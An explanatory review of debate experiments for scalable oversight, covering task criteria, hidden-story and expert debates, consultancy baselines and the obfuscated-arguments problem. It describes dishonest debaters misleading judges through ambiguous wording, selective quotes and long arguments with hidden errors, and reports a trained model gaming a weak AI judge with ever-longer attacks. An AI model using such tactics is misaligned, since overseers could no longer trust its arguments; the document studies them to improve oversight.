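# Designing debate experiments in which the debaters know more than the judge and the right answer is known

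## What a debate experiment has to measure, and nine criteria for a good task

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to replace direct human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that rate well. Direct feedback stops working once the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. In a debate, each model is rewarded for beating the other, which encourages it to expose flaws in the other's case.

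In their example, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The complete case for Bali would be a tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, prices and jet lag, too big for anyone to read. A debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong and each has chosen its best line, the result on that branch is evidence about the rest of the tree.

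Complexity theory offers a formal counterpart. Let H be a judge who can run any computation that takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the judge computes H(q) and can settle the problems in the class P. With one helper who supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y)", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

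Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. With real judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the most convincing argument a debater can find will be a true one.

### The missing answer key

That claim is awkward to test, as Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. People want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, because where one exists they could train a model on it directly. But without one, nobody can tell whether the judge reached the right answer.

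Irving and Askell's solution is to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Those answers form a key that is fixed independently of the debate, and debate succeeds when the judge's verdicts match it. Language models could not sustain an argument in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all three roles.

Researchers now treat such experiments as a form of "sandwiching", a term from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). In sandwiching, the model is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another, and the aim is to help the first group reach the second group's judgments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed this into a research programme in which the experts take part only in the final scoring. They also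 allowed a cheaper version that uses a dataset's existing labels instead of experts.

### The nine criteria

Irving and Askell define a "task" as the questions under debate plus the information the debaters and the judge receive. They list nine criteria for a good one.

1. The experimenters know the true answer. Whether a firm should call back one particular job applicant fails, because nobody holds the right answer. A partial key can still be useful here: most people would agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American.

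2. Some false answer is plausible. When the truth is obvious the honest debater wins however bad the judge is. Askell, in a 2018 talk about the same research, gave the example "Is it raining outside?", put to someone who can look outside.

3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, asking the judge directly is enough. Two people arguing over a short story that the judge has read just as carefully have little to add.

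4. A full proof of the answer is too long for the debate. Otherwise one debater can write it out and ignore the opponent. Take a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20 on average. For a judge who goes by averages, that one line ends the matter and leaves the liar nothing to work with.

5. The judge can check some facts, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. Suppose the two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will. One says heads, the other says tails, and no amount of skill on either side gives the judge a reason to prefer one of them.

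6. Nothing in the debaters' manner betrays the liar. People who lie may change their tone, avoid eye contact or need extra time, and an AI need do none of this, so a face-to-face debate is a poor test. Written transcripts help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, noticed that their dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and so kept each speech from the judge until both had arrived.

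7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically sound result. The numbers have to be large because researchers will want to compare many variants of debate. A topic that only a handful of specialists can argue about fails.

8. The task touches a known bias, so that experimenters can see whether debate corrects the bias or feeds it. Irving and Askell mark this one as optional. Whether a picture shows a cat or a dog is no use for the purpose, whereas psychologists already have a collection of gambles that reproduces 14 known biases.

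9. The task resembles the work that people would want from an advanced AI, in science, mathematics or ethics. This is an ideal more than a requirement, and Irving and Askell's own first prototype, a guessing game about cat and dog pictures, falls well short of it.

Experimenters have met the third criterion in different ways. Some create an information gap by showing the debaters an image or text that the judge isn't allowed to see. Others create an expertise gap by recruiting debaters who know a field that the judge doesn't. More recently, researchers have created a capability gap by having strong AI models debate before a weaker judge model that sees the same material.

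### Where the criteria collide

Irving and Askell doubted that one experiment could satisfy the whole list. The first two criteria are hard to satisfy together, because the question must be easy enough for the experimenters to be sure of the answer but hard enough for the judge to be fooled. Realism adds to the difficulty. Specialists can argue about interesting questions, but most have trained only to tell the truth, and too few can lie well about their field to supply thousands of debates. People also tend to disagree about the answers to questions that stir up prejudice, so the eighth criterion makes the first harder to meet.

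It also makes the seventh criterion harder to meet, as a recent experiment shows. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took detective stories with known culprits and generated 68 debates about who was guilty. In 64 of them, one side used a rhetorical device (early anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or length) aimed at a particular bias. The truthful side used the device in half of these debates and the lying side in the other half. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved toward the side with the device by 8.6 percentage points, a clear effect. The estimates for individual devices ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero because too few judges had seen each one. The pooled figure also reflects only devices that had already shown promise, because the researchers kept only debates in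 which the device had swayed at least one AI judge and had pushed none the other way.

Irving and Askell recommend running many experiments, each covering some of the criteria, though they concede that this takes longer and could miss how the criteria interact.

### Bad liars and false success

An experiment can make a working method look bad or a failing method look good. Irving and Askell worried mainly about the second error. They expected supervision to get harder as AI systems improve, so a failure in an easy laboratory setting is more believable than a success there. Finding a failure would also leave time to try other methods. Several of their criteria guard against misleadingly good results. Obvious answers, short proofs and nervous liars all help the honest debater for reasons unrelated to the judge. The unseen coin example could make a working method look bad, because the judge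 can only guess.

The same worry explains the word "winning" in the question they want an experiment to answer: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Most people have had little practice at building a coherent false story, and some dislike doing it. With randomly chosen debaters, the honest side may win simply because the dishonest side lies badly. An AI trained to win debates would not have that weakness. So the experimenter has to train the debaters, let them practise against one another and keep the winners before measuring the judge. A new task may require new debaters or more training. Even then, a better lie may exist that nobody has found.

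Training can uncover such strategies. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the attacks grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrain the players. An experiment with untrained debaters could easily have missed this problem.

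Greater skill does not always help the debater who is lying, though. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew as AI debaters became more persuasive. They made debaters more persuasive mainly by having them generate several drafts and picking the most convincing, which is a much weaker search for winning lies than training is. Their result is encouraging, but the proviso still applies.

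### Floors, ceilings and consultancy

The basic measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final choice matches the answer key. It means little without a floor. The direct-answer baseline supplies one: the judge's accuracy with no help at all. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, took a similar reading by asking each judge for an answer before the debate. Their human judges finished at 57.6%, which looks hardly better than tossing a coin until one learns that they had started at 41.3%. (The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic.)

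Experimenters measure the ceiling by giving someone full access to the material. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on questions about stories. The judges scored 48% with neither the story nor a debate (the floor), 76% after a debate but without the story, and 92.5% with the whole story (the ceiling). Debate closed about six tenths of the gap between floor and ceiling.

A judge who hears a debate about a hidden story learns something about the story, but might learn as much from a single talkative helper. To find out what the second debater contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison called consultancy. The judge questions one adviser, whom the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the total length is the same in both formats. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback,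 in which an expert argues as hard for a wrong answer as for a right one. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges with such an adviser scored 54%.

However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would count it as strong evidence for debate if judges did much better with it than on their own, and as stronger evidence still if they matched judges who had the full text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that an adviser may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen.

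Letting the adviser choose brings a different trouble, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out. Free to pick a side on a sample of school mathematics problems, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed every word would score above 90% while supervising nothing. They propose measuring how much better truth pays than falsehood:

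agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for it. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so an agent does slightly better by arguing for the true answer. The credulous judge believes both agents equally, so the difference is zero. When two identical debaters write simultaneously, both probabilities come from the same transcript and add up to one, which makes the new measure equivalent to scoring the judge. Accuracy figures from such debates therefore remain usable, but the consultancy figures printed beside them need careful interpretation.

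## Hiding information from the judge: images, stories and verified quotes

The simplest way to make debaters know more than a judge is to show them something the judge can't see. The experimenters can see it too, so they know the right answer. Almost anyone can be the judge, because the judge only has to be unfamiliar with one picture or story.

### The single-pixel game

In Irving and Askell's first prototype, described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can write what they like and draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees the rectangles without the photograph underneath. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie.

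Nobody can tell from one pixel whether a picture shows a dog, so the honest player has to narrow the disagreement until a single pixel can settle it. In the paper's example, the honest player outlines a long, floppy ear. The liar says it is the pointy ear of a cat. The honest player answers that part of the head would then have to be in a certain spot, where there is only brick. The liar says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks. The honest player replies that a certain small rectangle would then contain an edge between brick and ear, but the whole rectangle is one colour. The liar resigns. Each excuse committed the liar to a claim about a smaller part of the picture, and a single pixel could disprove the last claim.

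The game meets most of the nine criteria. The debaters can see the answer at a glance, while the judge can't rule out either animal. A full proof would be a huge list of pixels, but each revealed pixel is a fact the judge can check. Pictures are also plentiful. However, the game is unrealistic and has no obvious connection to known biases.

A judge can also ruin the game by making the liar give themselves away, for example by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player describes what is there, while the liar has to quickly invent consistent details about an animal. Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not treat this as a finding, because an AI might not find it hard to lie quickly.

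### Building a task from a hidden story

A long text makes for a more realistic debate than a photograph. Most experimenters take their texts and questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, most of them science fiction stories. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. One group of annotators then had 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. A second group read the whole text without a time limit, and their majority vote became the answer key. Pang and colleagues threw out questions that had no majority answer or that most of the untimed annotators found ambiguous. The questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong, about half the total, form a subset called QuALITY-HARD.

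Michael and colleagues built a debate task from QuALITY-HARD, keeping only the questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. They dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, because a single quotation might settle the debate. For the false answer, they used the wrong option that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor.

They used only fiction, so that judges couldn't answer from general knowledge. This worked, since in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

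Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted real quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that the wording was genuine. The average story had 27,700 characters, so in each round the two debaters could together quote at most 500 characters, or about 1.8% of it. Debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were finished, so a delay could not reveal which debater was lying. After each round the judge could ask questions, and the judge also gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

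With no limit on rounds, the debaters could eventually quote the entire story and the judge would no longer be ignorant. Michael and colleagues discouraged this with a small charge for each extra round:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the true answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the true answer 80% after continuing twice scores log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. A judge who gives it 50% and stops immediately scores log₂(0.5) = −1. Confident mistakes score much lower. Giving the true answer only 1% scores about −6.6 before the penalty for continuing. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting what they actually believe. The penalty did not apply to debaters, because it would have given those who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

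### From null results to positive ones

The earliest experiments with QuALITY only partly hid the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts. The writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge to choose a wrong answer as for a right one. Judges had 90 seconds with the full story, either alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments.

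About half the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best distractor. On these, adding the excerpts raised judges' scores from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%. Adding the arguments as well didn't improve scores further (71.7%). Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

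One possible reason was that neither writer replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, picked the better half of their judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when they had counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most of the counter-arguments responded to the other side.

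Michael and colleagues reported the first clear success, with the story fully hidden from judges and with debaters drawn mainly from New York University's debate team. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The evidence for the ten-point gap is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, by which time the group of debaters had changed. Judges were also overconfident, and were right in only 88% of the debates where they were at least 95% confident.

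When GPT-4 did the arguing, the gap between debate and consultancy disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked better with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was so bad at misleading judges.

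Khan and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 drafts of each speech and submit the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate run with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers. The stories are publicly available, so an AI judge might have remembered them from training, but the 48% suggests this didn't happen, because a judge that remembered them would have scored well above 50%.

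The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for AI judges is weaker evidence for debate than its size suggests. Julian Michael pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, however good the arguments are. The ten-point gap among human judges is better evidence, and it matches the gap that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

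Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried to make the judge less gullible by training GPT-4-Turbo on earlier human verdicts until its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates in front of this judge. At each turn the small model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

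Arnesen and colleagues also split consultancy into three versions to see which part of debate helps:

- With a single consultant, the judge scored 68%.
- With one consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged, the judge scored 72%.
- With both consultants' speeches shown together, although neither consultant had seen the other's, the judge scored 75%.

Full debate scored 77%. Of its nine-point advantage over a single consultant, seven points therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and at most two came from the debaters answering each other. Debates with one round, where neither debater could reply, did as well as debates with two. This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which depends on one debater refuting the other's lies. Either these small models refute badly or the judge makes little use of their refutations.

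### Why the results diverge

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their debates could always continue for another round, so debaters had to be ready to defend any claim. Their judges could ask questions. And their judges couldn't read the story, whereas a judge who skims it for even 90 seconds may learn more from the text than from the debate.

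Later results make debate length and judges' questions less likely explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Together with the one-round debates of Arnesen and colleagues, these findings leave the hidden story as the most likely explanation.

The researchers also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two debaters are better than one adviser. Two debaters can be better than one adviser even if arguments add nothing to well-chosen excerpts, and Khan and colleagues' experiments with quotations suggest that this is what happened.

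### What verified quotes contribute

In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters mark their quotations and software looks for the same words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels the quote as verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

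Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running three forms of debate with AI models as debaters and judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The same order held for consultancy. Adding arguments to quotes lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that people's accuracy rose when they saw excerpts, then fell slightly when arguments were added. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because a debate made only of quotes is hard for people to read and unlike how anyone would use a language model.

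Verifying a quote shows only that the words appear in the source. In one of the stories that Parrish and colleagues used, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the false one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story has no bounty hunters, but the writer defending the false answer quoted a real line about the ship's "masters" and argued that they were probably bounty hunters because bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. A judge who can't see the rest of the story has to rely on the other side to say that there are no bounty hunters in it.

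That reply is hard to prove with a quotation, since no passage shows that something is missing. Other true answers depend on the tone of a whole story or on something the author only implies. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. (A debate could fall into several categories.) The most common problem, in 67%, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Better debaters could fix that, but they would still struggle when the text has no decisive passage.

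### How reliable is the answer key?

Questions about what a story implies also put the answer key in doubt. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of their questions had one right answer and one plainly false one, while others, such as questions about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one better than the other. They thought that this second kind might be truly debatable. A judge who chooses the answer marked wrong on such a question may have a reasonable opinion.

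Pang and colleagues checked the answer key by giving 367 questions to new readers with the full texts. The readers' majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The people who wrote the questions also disagreed with the key about 4% of the time. Debate experimenters use the hard questions because a judge might be fooled on them, but the key is also least reliable on those questions.

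Michael and colleagues had removed every question on which careful readers disagreed, so they expected a cleaner answer key. They checked by asking debaters after each debate to rate how correct the official answer was, from 1 to 5. Debaters gave 10% of the answers a 3 (completely arguable) and another 3% a 1 or a 2. If a perfect judge matched the key on every answer rated 4 or 5 and on half of those rated 3, it would agree with the key on 87% + 5% = 92% of questions. Michael and colleagues put this ceiling at about 92.5%, and the difference probably comes from rounding. The true ceiling could be higher, because debaters may have guessed which answer the key favoured even when they disagreed with it.

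Given this ceiling, the 84% that judges scored in human debates is 8.5 points below the best score they could expect, rather than 16 points below a possible 100%. A judge who scores 88%, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, has little room to improve, so a better form of debate could be hard to detect on these questions.

Disputed questions also change what the debate is about. Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer marked as correct, so on a badly written question a sensible judge would try to work out what the question writer had in mind, which takes a different skill from finding the truth.

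Stricter filtering helps but leaves fewer questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every careful reader agreed with the key and found the question unambiguous, and if the question writer's own answer also matched the key. They also removed options such as "all of the above" by hand. With human judges, they could use only one question per story, because a judge who has heard one debate about a story already knows something about it. This left them with 200 usable questions. Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many QuALITY questions had only three careful readers.

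### A judge who lacks only the text

The main objection to all these experiments is that the judge lacks only the story. Anyone who can follow the debate could also read the text and answer the question, usually correctly, in an hour or so. Researchers hope debate will help people supervise systems whose reasoning they can't match, but in these experiments the debaters don't reason better than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an objection from 2024 that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how well QuALITY experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues both list the narrow gap between debaters and judge among their limitations.

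Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge can't be quoted. Debaters settled these questions by revealing a few percent of a story, but an expert's intuition, or a pattern a model has learned from millions of examples, may have no short passage behind it that a debater could show a judge.

Researchers still use the design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that a judge who sees only the transcript must base its decision on the quality of the arguments. Khan and colleagues' quote experiment makes that doubtful, since their judge did better without any arguments.

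Khan and colleagues give more practical reasons for hiding the story. A judge who can read it may ignore the debaters and work out the answer alone, so hiding it makes the judge use the debate. Hiding it also lets experimenters use the most capable model available as the judge, an advantage because weaker models were poor at weighing arguments. A long story gives the debater defending a wrong answer plenty of lines that seem to support it. On other datasets, debaters in that position often conceded, because their training had made them inclined to be honest. Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without hidden text, mostly without success.

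These are good reasons to expect a clear result from hidden stories, but they don't show that the result would carry over to a judge who has all the material but can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues later found that judges did better with debate than on their own when the text was hidden from them, but the same comparison gave mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden.

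## Using real expertise: specialist debaters and lay judges

A layperson can read a whole debate about physics and still not know who is right. To test debate on such questions, Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* having two people who know a field debate a question from it in front of a layperson. The field could be science or law, but debaters are easier to find if it can also be a hobby, local customs or cricket.

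The answer key is whatever the two debaters, or their field as a whole, agree on. Irving and Askell call this approximate truth and think it is good enough for an informative experiment. The experimenters also decide which facts the judge can check, and anything else a debater says may be a lie. In a physics debate, for example, they might let each debater quote a sentence from Wikipedia, but not from a page that answers the question outright.

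### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell tried this informally with colleagues at OpenAI. Their first question was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. BPP is defined similarly, except that the computer may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. Most specialists believe the two classes are equal, meaning that coin flips don't let a computer solve any more problems in polynomial time.

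To avoid giving the liar away, the debaters wrote nearly the whole transcript with little input from the lay judge in the room. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected this easily fixed mistake.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's N inputs makes its output true. The circuit is built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, and trying every setting takes 2^N steps. The liar claimed a quantum algorithm needs only about N² steps. The honest debater said the number of steps probably grows as 2^(cN), with c between about a tenth and a half. For 100 inputs, N² is 10,000, while 2^(N/2), the top of the honest debater's range, is about a million billion.

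After some long detours, the liar described the algorithm. It starts with every input set to zero and gradually moves toward a setting that solves the problem. In quantum mechanics, each setting has an amplitude, and squaring the size of the amplitude gives the probability of observing that setting. The liar said that each step subtracts a small amount from the amplitude of the starting setting and adds the same amount to the amplitude of the solution.

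Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater chose one stating that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to 1. The liar's rule breaks this. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.8 for the starting setting and 0.6 for the solution, so that the probabilities are 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Move 0.06 from one to the other and the total becomes:

0.74² + 0.66² = 0.5476 + 0.4356 = 0.9832

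Nearly 2% of the probability has vanished, which is impossible. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would restore the total. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit.

The judge believed the honest debater, and so did several other people who read the transcript afterwards. It is less clear that the algebra convinced them. The judge had admitted that much of the argument was "over my head", and had already complained that one of the liar's answers was weak. The honest debater's calculation also contained a sign error, which didn't affect the conclusion but which nobody in the debate pointed out. The quotation worked only because the liar never disputed that probabilities are squared amplitudes, a claim the judge had no way to check.

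The answer key rested on expert belief, because nobody had proved that quantum computers can't solve satisfiability quickly. A proof did exist for a restricted case, in which the algorithm can feed inputs into the circuit but can't look inside it. In that case, no algorithm can do better than 2^(N/2) steps. The liar rashly agreed to defend the fast algorithm for this case, where the claim was provably false. On the general question, the honest debater could have offered only indirect evidence and the opinion of most computer scientists.

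### Physics questions

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), describe a longer series of human debates that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. They experimented with hidden texts but settled on short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, because these make the judge deal with unfamiliar concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

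The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, or answered with questions of their own. Sometimes they framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that framing.

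Barnes and colleagues responded by having each debater split an argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. Liars then exploited vague wording. For example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with its air bubble or the ice alone, and a liar could use the first meaning to defend one step and the second to defend the next.

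Cross-examination helped with this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who didn't know what had happened since. In human debates, a teammate can play the copy. A liar who hadn't settled on one meaning in advance risked giving two different answers.

The team also learned that experimenters need to understand a question well enough to follow each claim, and that debaters need to know why the answer is right, not just that it is. A question about slinkies failed because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain it. Writing the dishonest case was also a good way to check the answer key. Several promising questions had a reasonable case for the other answer, which the team noticed only when they tried to argue for it.

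### Flaws that neither side can find

One dishonest tactic still worked under all the new rules. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes long arguments for a false answer that contain a few wrong steps, where neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

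Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number used as a challenge in cryptography. Mathematicians can show that it has prime factors without finding them. A liar who denies this picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this case, because finding factors is so much harder than checking the honest proof. They found the physics versions harder to distinguish from honest arguments.

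To build such an argument, the liar asserts a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The liar then keeps adding claims of the same kind. After enough of them, some are bound to be false, though even the liar doesn't know which, and a few false claims are enough to support a false conclusion.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one and had around 30 steps. The debaters' biggest disagreement over any final step was about 100% against 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to choose the right side.

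The original theory assumed that debaters could always find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that real debaters can be trusted to expose a false argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or if it would take many errors to make it fail. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experiment that uses only questions where experts immediately spot the flaws in false arguments will therefore make debate look better than it is. It makes sense to include harder questions, and to test beforehand whether an honest expert with plenty of time can find the error in each false argument.

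The evidence on obfuscated arguments so far consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they did not measure how often the arguments fool judges. Carro and colleagues note that theorists have since proposed prover–estimator debate, a format meant to reduce the problem.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets of long solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors, so an experimenter can check whether the honest debater attacked the real flaw as well as whether the judge chose correctly. In March 2025, experts still beat the best models on some of these tasks, though models have improved a great deal since.

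### Measuring the expertise gap with GPQA

A doctorate doesn't guarantee that someone knows the answer to a particular question. David Rein and colleagues addressed this in GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and then other specialists in the same field and highly skilled people from outside it tried to answer them.

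According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts scored 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified afterward.

A score of 65% also means that specialists disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time. The Diamond subset reduces this problem by keeping only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection slightly exaggerates the gap between specialists and non-experts, because some non-experts were unlucky.

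GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90%. They now know enough to replace human specialists as debaters, and researchers have held AI debates on GPQA questions. But the 34% no longer reflects how well a layperson with internet access can do, since the layperson can ask a chatbot. Experimenters who want a lay judge to stay ignorant now have to restrict what the judge looks up. When a model that scores above 90% disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

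### Arguing about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used AI debaters to test people who already had strong opinions. GPT-4o argued both sides of 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked them against journal articles. An AI model screened them against six requirements, most from Irving and Askell's list, and the researchers made the final selection by hand.

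The researchers collected misinformation as well as reliable sources so that the lying side had something to cite. Judges could read what the debaters cited but couldn't open the articles. The misinformation makes it easier to argue for a false claim, but a judge who can tell a scientific journal from a dubious website may spot the liar without following the argument.

The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They judged each claim before and after hearing the arguments. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges most when the judges had started with the right answer, which they kept only 49.3% of the time.

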